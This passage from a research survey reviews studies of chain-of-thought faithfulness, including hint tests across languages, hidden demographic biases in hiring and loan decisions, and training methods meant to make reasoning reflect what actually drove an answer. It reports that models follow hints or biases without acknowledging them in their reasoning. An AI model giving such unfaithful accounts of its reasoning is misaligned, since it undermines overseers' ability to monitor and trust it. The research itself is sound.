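Zhao and colleagues' high matching rates on mathematics come from a narrower test than Resck and colleagues used, so they aren't a clear counterexample. Zhao and colleagues' models often accepted a wrong number in the last line. Resck and colleagues changed a word anywhere in the chain or removed most of the text. A model can readily copy a final number in Thai without depending more on the steps before it. Larger models may also recall more facts in Swahili or Yoruba than models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. If so, the Reliance Hypothesis predicts a smaller difference between languages.

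Even if models rely more on their reasoning in languages other than English, that would not make the reasoning more likely to mention outside influences. Zaman and Srivastava found in English that a chain of thought can determine the answer and still leave out the hint that shaped it. None of the reliance measures would detect this omission, and the judges in the Persian study did not look for it. Researchers have run hint tests in other languages, but the rates at which models acknowledge the hints are hard to compare with English rates, for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

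More guessing also lowers the reported rate, as with hard exam questions, because a model that guesses more often will switch to the hinted option by chance more often. Accuracy in Yoruba is 31%, close to the 25% that guessing would give, so such switches could be common there.

The judge may add a further error, since all the detectors that Mohammad and colleagues tested were less accurate in a new language. If the question is in Swahili and the reasoning in English, a program that searches for Swahili phrases will miss an acknowledgement in English. Both problems would make a model look less faithful outside English than it is. Faithfulness could also differ between languages, in either direction. A model that cannot recall an answer may write more about the hint because it has little other information to use, or it may write a shorter and poorer chain that mentions fewer influences.

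It is therefore unknown whether English-only acknowledgement rates overstate or understate the rates in other languages. To find out, researchers would have to run the same questions with and without hints in each language, repeat the run without hints to count answers that change by chance, and have speakers of the language check the judge's decisions. They would also need to record the languages of the question, hint and reasoning separately. Even a careful comparison of eight or 11 languages would not establish the rates in others.

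## Different groups of people

A faithfulness test can vary the people a question describes, such as the applicant in a hiring decision, or the people who ask it, such as a user who mentions being a novice programmer. A model's reasoning could be faithful for applicants of every background and still be less faithful for some users than for others. Nearly all the evidence concerns the people described in the question.

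### Comparing real influence with claimed influence

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, varied the people described. They took 30 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, in a version that Turpin and colleagues had adapted for their 2023 bias tests. Most of the questions ask for a judgement about two people that the text does not settle. The method has four steps:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, such as the people's actions, their genders and the place.
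2. The helper rewrites the question to remove one concept, or to swap it between the two people, and leaves the rest alone.
3. The tested model reasons about each version and answers it, 50 times per version.
4. The helper reads the explanations of the original question and records how often they present each concept as a reason for the answer.

The causal effect of a concept is the average, over the rewritten versions, of

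D = Σ P′(y) · ln(P′(y) ÷ P(y)),

where P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) its probability after the change. D is 0 if the change makes no difference. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and the rates at which the explanations cite them. A score near 1 means that the explanations mostly cite the concepts that mattered, and a negative score means that they tend to cite the ones that mattered less. Because each question has only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues estimate the scores with a statistical model that shares information across questions.

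One question describes a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices, and asks who was trying to buy drugs. The possible answers are the man, the woman and "can't answer".

| Concept | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.07 | 100% | 0.03 | 10% | 0.07 | 100% |
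| Place | 0.02 | 0% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.01 | 0% |
| Order of arrival | 0.05 | 0% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.01 | 0% |
| Gender | 0.51 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Race and gender together | 1.24 | 0% | 0.02 | 54% | 0.06 | 0% |
| **Faithfulness score** | **−0.24** | | **0.35** | | **0.70** | |

In the original question, the person asking about prices was a White woman. GPT-4o usually declined to answer and chose her only 8% of the time. Without information on race and gender, it chose the person asking about prices 95% of the time. When a Black man asked about prices instead, GPT-4o chose him more than twice as often as it had chosen the White woman. Its explanations always cited the actions and never race or gender.

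GPT-4o's score is negative because the two identity rows have the largest effects but a citation rate of zero. Over the first three rows alone, the correlation would be about 0.80. Adding the identity rows lowers it to about −0.33, and the statistical model moves it to −0.24. If GPT-4o had also cited race and gender together in every explanation, the plain correlation would have been about 0.48.

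GPT-3.5 also left out race and gender, although together they affected its answers almost as much as the actions did. It still scored 0.70 because the concept it always cited had the largest effect. A model can therefore get a fairly high score without ever mentioning race.

Claude's score is harder to interpret. The model declined to answer about 90% of the time with or without the identity information, so all its effects lie between 0.01 and 0.03. The score is a correlation, which ignores the absolute size of the effects, so here it depends on differences little bigger than rounding. Claude often gave the risk of racial stereotyping as its reason for declining, which lowers its score because removing race had almost no effect. But the question's ambiguity and the mention of race may each have been enough to make it decline, in which case removing only one would show no effect.

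The 90% intervals for the three scores overlap (−0.74 to 0.30, −0.20 to 0.88 and 0.20 to 1.00), so we cannot rank the models from this question alone. The question also counts gender twice, because the helper changed gender when it was supposed to change only race.

Over all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, again with wide, overlapping intervals. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out that identity information had made it decline to answer. Matton and colleagues point out that leaving out social bias may do more harm, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher score. These results are for older models, from 2024 or earlier, which the researchers prompted to explain their answers step by step.

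### Hiring and loan decisions by newer models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on hiring, loans and university admissions, again varying the people described. A language model proposed concepts that might affect a decision and wrote two versions of each application, one that strengthened the concept and one that weakened it. Arcuschin and colleagues reported a hidden bias if the decisions shifted significantly and the reasoning cited the concept in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

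In hiring, five of the seven models had a hidden bias in favour of women, and five had a hidden bias in favour of applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black. Each bias changed the acceptance rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Whether a model cited gender depended partly on how the application revealed it. For Claude Sonnet 4, four of the six ways of varying gender produced a hidden bias, and in the other two the model cited gender too often for a bias to count as hidden.

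Claude Sonnet 4 also approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. The effect size and p-value imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 flipped by chance, a similar number of the 220 probably did too, and religion would explain only about 90 flips. The model could then have cited religion in as many as 47% of the cases where it mattered, well above the 30% limit. The test can also overstate how often the reasoning discloses religion's influence, because it counts a statement that religion was "not a factor" as citing religion, even when the statement is false.

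Both studies examine whether a model's reasoning mentions that a person's identity affected its answer. Neither compares how faithful the reasoning is across groups. For example, even if gender had no effect on decisions about applications, the reasoning could misreport the weight given to qualifications more often for women than for men.

### Explanations of decisions made elsewhere

Two studies from 2026 compare explanations of decisions about different groups of people, but in both the language model explains a decision it did not make. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each has two versions that differ only in who the person is, usually indicated by the name. The prompt states the decision, and the model has to justify it. Five models produced 400 pairs of explanations in total.

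Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, sentiment, hedging and reading level. The effect size, d, is the average absolute gap within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. It ranged from 0.46 for length to 0.86 for reading level. The table gives the average d for each kind of comparison, then two average signed differences (first group minus second). An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

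| People compared | Scenarios | Average d | Words | Distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 21 | 0.65 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities and White people | 29 | 0.71 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older and younger people | 15 | 0.68 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims and Christians | 8 | 0.82 | −14.2 | −1.55* |
| People with several minority traits and others | 7 | 0.72 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

Veldanda describes values of d above 0.8 as large, but they are not evidence that a model treats groups differently. Absolute gaps are never negative, so random variation in wording alone produces a positive average. If the signed differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, d would be about 1.3 (√(2/π) ÷ √(1 − 2/π)), higher than any of the eight overall values. The study needed pairs of names from the same group as a baseline but has none. The signed differences are more informative, and four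 of the 25 that Veldanda reports are significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

One of the eight measures is a proxy for faithfulness. The model justifies both its decision and the opposite one, and the proxy is 1 minus the similarity of the two texts, so an explanation that would fit acceptance and rejection equally well scores near 0. The average gap between groups was 0.126 (d = 0.57). Veldanda warns that the proxy is not a direct measure of faithfulness and can't separate explanations grounded in the decision from ones that vary for other reasons. Telling GPT-OSS 120B to ignore personal characteristics reduced its gap from 0.344 to 0.018, but its explanations may have become equally generic for everyone. The signed results leave out the proxy, so they don't show which groups scored lower on it.

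### Group labels and the features that go with them

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) could check explanations against a known answer. A conventional prediction model assessed loan applicants, employees, school pupils and law school applicants, and a standard method calculated how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down. For each person who faced an unfavourable decision, five language models received the three most influential features and their contributions, and wrote a narrative explaining the decision. Because these narratives explain another model's predictions and are not self-reports, their accuracy does not measure how faithful a chain of thought is.

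The study does show how a gap between groups can arise. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience suggests commitment. Among employees aged 21 to 30, 69% had one to five years of experience, compared with 16% of older employees. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct direction for the most influential feature in 34% of the narratives for younger employees and 67% for older employees.

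Van den Bulck and colleagues then changed only the stated age, labelling younger employees as older, and accuracy hardly changed (from 34% to 32%). But when they compared the relabelled employees with people who really were older, accuracy was 31% for the relabelled group and 68% for the older one. A researcher who had only swapped the label would have concluded that age made no difference, although younger employees received far more false explanations.

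Swapping a label measures the effect of the label alone, with everything else held fixed. If a model makes mistakes about people with short careers, swapping the label on a young person's profile won't remove those mistakes, because the career is still short. To measure the gap that people would actually encounter, researchers have to compare real profiles from each group. They can then use the label swap to help find the cause. Deleting information can fail for a similar reason. Matton and colleagues note that a model may still infer a person's race from their name after the race is deleted, which would make race seem less influential than it is.

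Some gaps between groups do come from the group label itself. Of the narratives Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for non-white law school applicants, 38% included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. When Van den Bulck and colleagues labelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The disclaimers took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. The narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less influential features when the prompt stated their race and 28.0% when it did not.

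Hiding protected characteristics, such as gender and age, from the models removed most differences of this kind but made some errors more common. GPT-4o-mini stated women's feature values correctly 95.6% of the time when it saw these characteristics and 84.2% when it did not. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant gap in faithfulness between groups. With 100 people per dataset, smaller gaps could have gone undetected.

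### Failures hidden in an average

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the direction of the most influential feature is about 52% across both age groups of Saudi employees, but this combined figure is not representative of either group.

An overall average can hide unfaithful explanations for a small group. The sample of German loan applicants had 98 foreign workers and 2 others. If every explanation for the 98 were faithful and both explanations for the others were unfaithful, the overall faithfulness rate would still be 98%. Reporting the lowest rate among the groups would reveal this failure, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

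The same problem limits what Matton and colleagues' averages can show about race, which appears in only 6 of their 30 questions. A model could score 0.8 on the other 24 questions and −0.2 on those 6 and still average 0.6, close to the scores they reported for Claude and GPT-4o.

Computing one correlation over the concepts from every question can produce Simpson's paradox, as in the results on confidence across languages. Suppose one question has two concepts with effects of 0.1 and 0.2, which the explanations cite 20% and 10% of the time, and another has two concepts with effects of 0.8 and 0.9, which they cite 90% and 80% of the time. In both questions, the explanations cite the concept with the smaller effect more often, so the correlation within each question is −1. The correlation over all four concepts is 0.96, because both effects and citation rates are higher in the second question.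 Matton and colleagues avoid this by scoring each question separately and then averaging the scores.

### The people who ask

Little evidence exists on whether faithfulness depends on who is asking. Gema and colleagues varied the user's politics and expertise, but their results do not show whether models leave these influences out of their chain of thought more often with novices than with experts.

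*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports that when users revealed personal details in requests for computer code, models often referred to those details in both their reasoning and their final responses, although the details were irrelevant to the programming problems. References to nationality, gender and experience were more common in the reasoning, while markers of language were more common in the responses. The references were less frequent on harder problems.

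Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions the user's details, such as nationality, doesn't measure faithfulness. A mention of nationality could be a faithful acknowledgement if nationality affected the code, but it could be an irrelevant remark or a false reason if it didn't. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* suggests that models use these details mainly to adjust language and style. To measure faithfulness, researchers would have to run a hint test with the user's details as the hint.

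*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) had models classify posts from HateXplain, a collection of texts labelled for hate speech, while playing people with different politics or education. One model labelled a post as normal when it played a right-wing person, and models wrote simpler reasoning when they played someone without formal education. The study measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, by comparing the words a model picked out as grounds for its label with the words people had marked. It also gave the personas to the models rather than to users, so it does not show how faithfully a model reasons for a right-wing user or for a user without formal education.

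## Whether training for faithfulness carries over to new conditions

Researchers have begun to train models to write more faithful chains of thought, which makes a good faithfulness score harder to interpret. Suppose developers train a model on examples in which it writes that it is deferring to a professor. The model may learn to write that sentence whenever the prompt names a professor and its answer matches the professor's. It would then acknowledge professor hints close to 100% of the time, even on new questions, but it might still leave out a loan applicant's religion when that religion changes its decision.

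A test has to change something that stayed constant in training to show whether a model has become more faithful in general or has only learned to produce a particular sentence. The table lists four possible changes, from smallest to largest.

| New in the test | What a good result rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The model memorised reasoning for particular questions | It learned a fixed sentence for each hint |
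| Dataset | The gain depends on the subject or format of the training questions | It learned a fixed sentence for each hint |
| Type of hint | The model reports only the hints it saw in training | It learned to comment on any remark that suggests an answer |
| Whole task | The gain is limited to such remarks | The new task happens to resemble the old one |

A condition also stops being held out if researchers look at its results while they are still adjusting the method.

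### Training a model to be predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it lets a second model predict how the first would answer a changed version of the question. For hints, the method has five steps:

1. The researchers take a question with two options and add a hint, which points to the wrong option 80% of the time.
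2. The model answers the question with and without the hint.
3. The second model, called the simulator, reads the hinted question, the chain of thought and the answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the version without the hint. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain, in up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
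5. Training makes the faithful and rewritten chains more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. Chains that helped or misled the simulator, compared with a prediction from the answer alone, get extra weight.

Hase and Potts repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds. The training allows the model to keep following hints, as long as its reasoning shows when it does. In one example, a trained model writes an argument for option A on a question about arson, then writes that it will defer to a Stanford professor and answers B.

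That example follows the format in the rewriting instructions. The rewriter has to argue for the answer the model gave without the hint and then state that the hint changed it. If the hint had no effect, the rewriter has to state that instead. A trained model will therefore probably mention the hint in most cases, whether or not it mattered, so a simple count of mentions would be a poor test. Hase and Potts use a measure called the G-mean:

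G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

Recall is the share of influenced cases in which the simulator correctly predicts a different answer without the hint. The false-alarm rate is the share of uninfluenced cases in which it wrongly predicts one. The usual hint test ignores the uninfluenced cases. A model that always claimed to follow the hint could have a recall of 100%, but its G-mean would be 0. A simulator that tossed a coin would have a G-mean of 50%. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall for the model gpt-oss-120b from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. If the false-alarm rate were exactly 3%, G-mean would rise from 34% to 92%.

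### New datasets and unseen hints

To test transfer between datasets, Hase and Potts trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with hints and tested it on three other datasets. The last column below is calculated assuming a false-alarm rate of 3% everywhere.

| Test questions | G-mean before | G-mean after | Influenced cases still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions (used in training) | 51% | 79% | 35% |
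| ARC, school science | 55% | 90% | 17% |
| ETHICS, everyday moral judgements | 36% | 64% | 58% |
| MedQA, medical board exams | 25% | 72% | 47% |

The gains on new datasets are at least as large as the gain on MMLU, so they do not depend on the subject of the training questions. But the G-mean makes the remaining failures look smaller than they are. With few false alarms, a score of 72% still means the simulator misses almost half of the influenced cases.

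The high score on ARC may be partly due to how easy the questions are. If a model nearly always gets a question right, a wrong answer alone suggests that a hint changed its answer. In a separate experiment, Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b on ARC, where it answered 98.5% of questions correctly without a hint. Before training, a simulator that saw only the answer had a G-mean of 57%, and one that also read the reasoning had 61%. After training, they had 57% and 84%, so nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning. The transfer results don't include an answer-only score, so it is unclear how much of those scores the answer alone could explain.

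Hase and Potts label the MMLU result in the transfer experiment as in-distribution, which suggests that training and testing used the same six hints. These were a code comment marking an option, a tick marking an option, two versions of a leaked answer key, and the opinions of two professors. Another experiment used six unseen hints: the model's own earlier answer, a memory from school, a plea from someone about to lose their job, a request from a creationist writing a book, the word of a homeschooling mother, and a ouija board.

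On MMLU questions with the unseen hints, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 81%. A version trained only by rewarding good chains, without any rewriting, levelled off at about 67%, and its chains grew from 137 to 187 words. Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% on the hints it had trained on and from 35% to 70% on the unseen ones. A fixed sentence for each hint cannot explain these results, because Qwen3-235B had never seen a training example about a ouija board. It also could not have succeeded by claiming every time that the hint influenced it, since that would have ruined its score.

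The 81% may be an underestimate, because some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. The unseen hints changed 16% of gpt-oss-120b's answers, compared with 35% for the training hints, and two runs of the same question without a hint disagreed 4% of the time. Up to a quarter of the changes under unseen hints could therefore be chance. However, every unseen hint names one option as the answer. A model could do well by learning to look for such a statement and compare it with its own conclusion. That would not help with influences that are not stated.

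### Where the training failed

Hase and Potts also trained Qwen3-235B on four hints that argue against an option, such as a code comment that marks it as incorrect. The questions had only two options, so ruling one out was the same as pointing to the other. The model reached a perfect score on the training questions but did not learn to report the same hints on new ones, where its G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts relate this to earlier findings that language models handle negation badly.

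The method also works on changes that have nothing to do with hints, though the gains were much smaller. A language model altered each question, for instance by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance, and the simulator predicted the answer to the altered version. On SNLI, reading the chain of thought improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points after. On questions about everyday morality and law, predictions improved because the trained model's answers became more consistent, not because its reasoning became more informative. There was no gain on MMLU.

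Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. A model that learned to report hints did not become more predictable on altered questions, and a model that learned to be more predictable on altered questions did not get better at reporting hints. This comparison is the nearest they come to changing the whole task.

One of their other experiments suggests a reason. They put the hint in the second question, whose answer the simulator had to predict, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react to a hint it could not see. Its explanation could discuss the wrong hint, and a remark about code comments did not help the simulator when the second question quoted a professor. A visible hint gives the model something specific to explain, but most questions contain many details that might have affected the answer, with no sign of which one someone will later ask about.

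All these results also use the measure that the training rewarded. In each experiment, the one simulator model named both supplied the training signal and scored the outcome. A chain that suits this simulator may be less clear to a person or to another program. Hase and Potts found that their method worked with both simulators they tried in training, but that does not show that a chain written for one is equally clear to the other.

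### Mathematics training without hints

Jia and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without rewarding it for mentioning anything. The training strengthened whatever led the model to correct answers. Normally this includes the processing that happens as the model writes its answer, when it can still read the question directly. The model can therefore learn to improve its answers in a way that bypasses its chain of thought.

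Their main method, CoT Gradient, leaves the solutions and rewards alone and restricts which parts of the text the weights can learn from. In a layer of the network, let each row of X represent one token, let W be the weights and b a constant, and let m be 1 for tokens in the chain of thought and 0 for all others. The layer computes

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The function sg, short for stop-gradient, returns W unchanged but makes the training treat it as a fixed number. The two terms add up to the usual output XW + b, so the model behaves exactly as before. But when the training works out how to adjust W, only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute. Improvements therefore have to come from better processing of the reasoning. The restriction is not absolute, because the same weights also process the question and the answer, and any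 adjustment affects them too.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints on DAPO-Math, a collection of about 17,000 problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. The model trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about as often as one with ordinary training and was equally accurate without them. When the model with ordinary training followed a hint, its chains mentioned the hint less and less as training went on. With CoT Gradient, explicit mentions stayed stable and implicit mentions rose to about 90%.

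CoT Gradient changes what a model learns during training, but the DAPO-Math prompts contained no hints, so there was no copying habit for it to prevent. Both versions of the model probably kept whatever tendency to trust hints they started with. In an earlier experiment with simple arithmetic, the training prompts did contain hints, 75% of which were right, and ordinary training taught the model to copy them. CoT Gradient partly prevented this, and the model solved more of the problems with wrong hints. Jia and colleagues explain why the two versions differ in how often they mention hints. If the answer depends more on the chain of thought, a hint has to enter the chain to affect the answer, and a reader can see it there.

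The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In the arithmetic experiment, a chain counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number. A model that follows the hint gives that number as its answer, so if the implicit measure works the same way here, any chain that ends by stating its result will count. The model could distort its calculation to reach the hinted number without ever referring to the hint. Explicit mentions are the better measure, and on those CoT Gradient's advantage is that it avoided a decline. That result is still useful because it suggests that ordinary training on correct answers can make a model less likely to mention hints it never saw in training.

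Jia and colleagues also report that their gradient-based measures improved. These measures calculate how much the answer depends on the question's tokens and how much on the chain of thought's tokens, which is close to what CoT Gradient is designed to change. The hint test is more independent of the training, which never rewarded mentioning the hint.

### Hiding the question from the answer

*CASE* counts a chain of thought as faithful if the question affects the answer only through the chain. The method has two parts. The first is training on four kinds of example:

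- a question with its normal reasoning and answer;
- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model has to adopt;
- the question with a false hint from an MIT professor, where the reasoning and answer stay the same;
- the reasoning and answer with the question removed.

The second part is a mask that operates whenever the model is used. It stops the model from reading the question directly while writing its answer, but the model can still read the reasoning and the answer options.

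The study uses four measures of reliance: the filler test, the early-answering test, how often different reasoning changes the answer, and how often the answer stays the same when only the question changes. The combined score is the fourth root of their product. This score is also called a G-mean, but it does not use recall or false alarms and is not comparable with the G-mean in Hase and Potts.

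The cross-dataset tests used three models and two pairs of datasets. In one pair, the models were trained on ARC-Challenge and answered questions from OpenBookQA. In the other, they were trained on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA and answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy. The trained models' average score over the six tests was 0.650, against 0.366 for untrained models. None of three other training methods did better than the untrained models on average.

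This looks like strong transfer, but the mask accounts for most of it. The study also tested the mask on untrained models, using ARC-Easy, which makes it possible to separate the two parts:

| Model, tested on ARC-Easy | Untrained | Untrained, with mask | Trained on StrategyQA, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 0.627 | 0.614 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.279 | 0.580 | 0.626 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.696 |

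Training on another dataset raised the scores of two of the models by about 0.05 and slightly lowered the third's. Even when the dataset stayed the same, training without the mask lowered the combined score in seven of 12 model-dataset combinations. The mask works on a new dataset because someone switches it on there, so its effect is weak evidence of what the models learned.

The mask also raises some of the scores almost by definition. When it hides the question and dots replace the reasoning, the model has little left except the answer options, and a random guess among four options would differ from the original answer 75% of the time. With dots in place of the reasoning, Llama changed its answer 4% of the time before training and 64% of the time in the transfer test. The answer depends on the chain of thought in this set-up, but the model can see the question and any hint while writing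 the chain, so a hint it doesn't acknowledge can still distort the reasoning. The study doesn't test for this.

### Steps that the evidence supports

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in another sense. Its models answer questions that require several facts from a set of documents, and a reasoning step counts as faithful if the evidence needed for the answer supports it. If that evidence is missing, the model should say it doesn't know.

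The reward depends on how the model performed before training. If it answered 60% of questions correctly and 30% incorrectly, it gains 0.3 for a correct answer, loses 0.6 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for refusing a question it could have answered. A program also checks each step against the evidence. Supported steps get more credit than unsupported ones when the solution succeeds, and a smaller penalty when it fails.

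Gui and colleagues then tested the models on two sets of math problems, MATH500 and GSM8k. On average, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers, which they call the hallucination rate, fell by 8.4. Correct answers, wrong answers and unnecessary refusals add up to 100%, so if both figures have the same baseline, refusals fell by about 2.4 points. In that case, the rise in accuracy and the fall in hallucination mostly reflect the same change.

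The share of supported steps is a more informative measure of the reasoning. It improved by 31.1% on the kind of question used in training and by 6.5% on new kinds, so only about a fifth of the gain carried over. The mathematics problems also lack the documents that defined the evidence in training, so a supported step may not mean the same thing in both settings.

Even a perfect score would not show whether the chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer, because the required evidence describes how the model should have reasoned.

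### What the tests held out

| Test | Changed | Stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Potts, new datasets | Dataset | Measure and probably the hints |
| Hase and Potts, unseen hints | Type of hint | Dataset and measure |
| Jia and colleagues, DAPO-Math | Hints appear for the first time | Dataset |
| *CASE* | Dataset, and in half the tests the question format | Measures and mask |
| Gui and colleagues | Task, from documents to mathematics | Measure |

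Only the DAPO-Math experiment measured behaviour that the training had not targeted. In *CASE*, training and testing overlap especially closely, because the same prompt produced the altered reasoning for both the training examples and one of the four measures. High scores on the training measure show that the training achieved its immediate aim. To show that a model has become more faithful in general, researchers would have to train with one measure and test with another, for example by giving a model from Counterfactual Simulation Training the reversed factual questions that Arcuschin and colleagues used.

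None of these tests changed the language. Counterfactual Simulation Training teaches a model to write English sentences about deferring to someone, but the model may not write equivalent sentences when it reasons in Swahili.

None compared groups of people either. Two of the unseen hints come from users with a stated background, a creationist and a person taught at home, but the hints also differ in wording and in the source of the answer, so any difference in results could come from those details. A proper comparison would keep the hint the same and change only the user's background.

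The 81% for gpt-oss-120b is a single figure for all six unseen hints, so the simulator could have failed completely on one of them. If each hint influenced the same number of answers, a simulator that caught every case for five hints and none for the ouija board, with no false alarms, would have a G-mean of √(5 ÷ 6), or 91%.

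## Defining and estimating worst-case faithfulness

Because an average can hide a complete failure in one condition, a claim about every condition needs a different summary of the results. Suppose researchers test K conditions, and in condition c they find n_c influenced cases and an acknowledgement rate of r_c. They can combine the rates in four ways:

- The pooled rate, Σ n_c·r_c ÷ Σ n_c, gives every case the same weight.
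- The equal-weight mean, Σ r_c ÷ K, gives every condition the same weight.
- The minimum, min r_c, is the rate in the lowest condition.
- The mean of the lowest fraction is the average over the worst part of the conditions, such as the worst 40%.

Worst-case faithfulness is the minimum of the true rates F(m, c, t, j). The observed rates r_c estimate these from a limited number of cases, so the lowest observed rate is a poor estimate of the lowest true rate when there are many conditions or few cases.

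Young published enough counts to calculate all four summaries for 12 models combined. The table's last column shows the number of cases that Sonnet 4 marked as unacknowledged, divided by the 5,976 runs for each type of hint (498 questions put to each of 12 models).

| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, combined judge | Unacknowledged influence per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
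| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% | 7.0 |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% | 15.7 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% | 7.7 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% | 10.6 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% | 11.2 |
| **Pooled rate** | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% | |
| **Equal-weight mean** | | 63.3% | 79.0% | |
| **Mean of the lowest two types** | | 44.7% | 64.5% | |
| **Minimum** | | 35.5% | 60.4% | |

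Under Sonnet 4, the pooled rate is almost twice the minimum. Consistency hints, which are statements that the model chose an option earlier, rarely changed an answer, so they make up only 6% of the cases in the pooled rate.

The worst condition is consistency under Sonnet 4 but metadata under the combined judge, so the choice of judge would change which problem a developer tried to fix. The lowest rate under either judge is 35.5%, which is a cautious estimate but includes any mistakes the stricter judge makes. We would need human labels to determine which condition is worse.

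The ranking changes again in the last column. Consistency hints have the lowest acknowledgement rate but cause the fewest unacknowledged influences, because they influence so few answers. Sycophancy hints cause more than twice as many. Young's companion paper ranks sycophancy above grader hints by influence, which conflicts with these counts, but both sources put consistency last among the five. Worst-case acknowledgement is the right measure for someone who already knows that a hint changed the answer and wants to know whether the reasoning reveals it. For limiting hidden influence in ordinary use, the better measure is the highest figure in the last column.

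### The mean of the lowest fraction

Statisticians know the mean of the lowest fraction as conditional value at risk, a measure of how bad the worst part of a distribution is on average. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* defines it for groups by letting an imagined opponent choose the weights, within a limit. That 2025 paper measures losses, where high is bad. For faithfulness, where low is bad, the same definition becomes

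lowest-fraction mean = the smallest possible Σ q_c·r_c, with every q_c ≤ π_c ÷ α and Σ q_c = 1.

Here π_c is the normal weight of condition c, q_c is the weight that the opponent gives it, and α is the fraction. With five hint types of equal weight and α = 0.4, no type can receive more than 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. The opponent therefore puts half the weight on consistency and half on sycophancy, which gives 44.7%. If α is 1, the opponent cannot change the weights, so the result is the ordinary mean. If α is no larger than the normal weight of the worst condition, the result is the minimum.

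The normal weights also affect the result. If each type's weight is its share of influenced cases, the worst 20% contains all the consistency cases and about 1,405 sycophancy cases, and its mean is 48.1%. With equal weights, the worst 20% is consistency alone, at 35.5%. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with proposing this measure for fairness in 2019, as the worst average loss among subgroups of a given size. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) recommends it as a more lenient standard than the single worst group. That paper reverses the scale, so that α near 1 is the strict end, and a researcher who reports "α = 0.9" therefore has to say which convention applies.

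### Worst groups, regions and languages

Researchers used worst-case scores for image and text classifiers before the field began to measure chain-of-thought faithfulness. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided each dataset into groups and reported accuracy in the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy. For one dataset, they placed photographed birds on new backgrounds, with waterbirds usually over water and landbirds usually over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model with standard training classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. For recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

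Sagawa and colleagues also connect the worst group to changes in the mix of groups. If q_c is the share of cases from condition c, the overall rate is Σ q_c·F_c. This is a weighted average of the separate rates, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when every case comes from the worst condition. Worst-case faithfulness is therefore the lowest overall rate that any mix of the listed conditions could produce, so it guarantees a minimum without anyone having to predict which mix users will bring.

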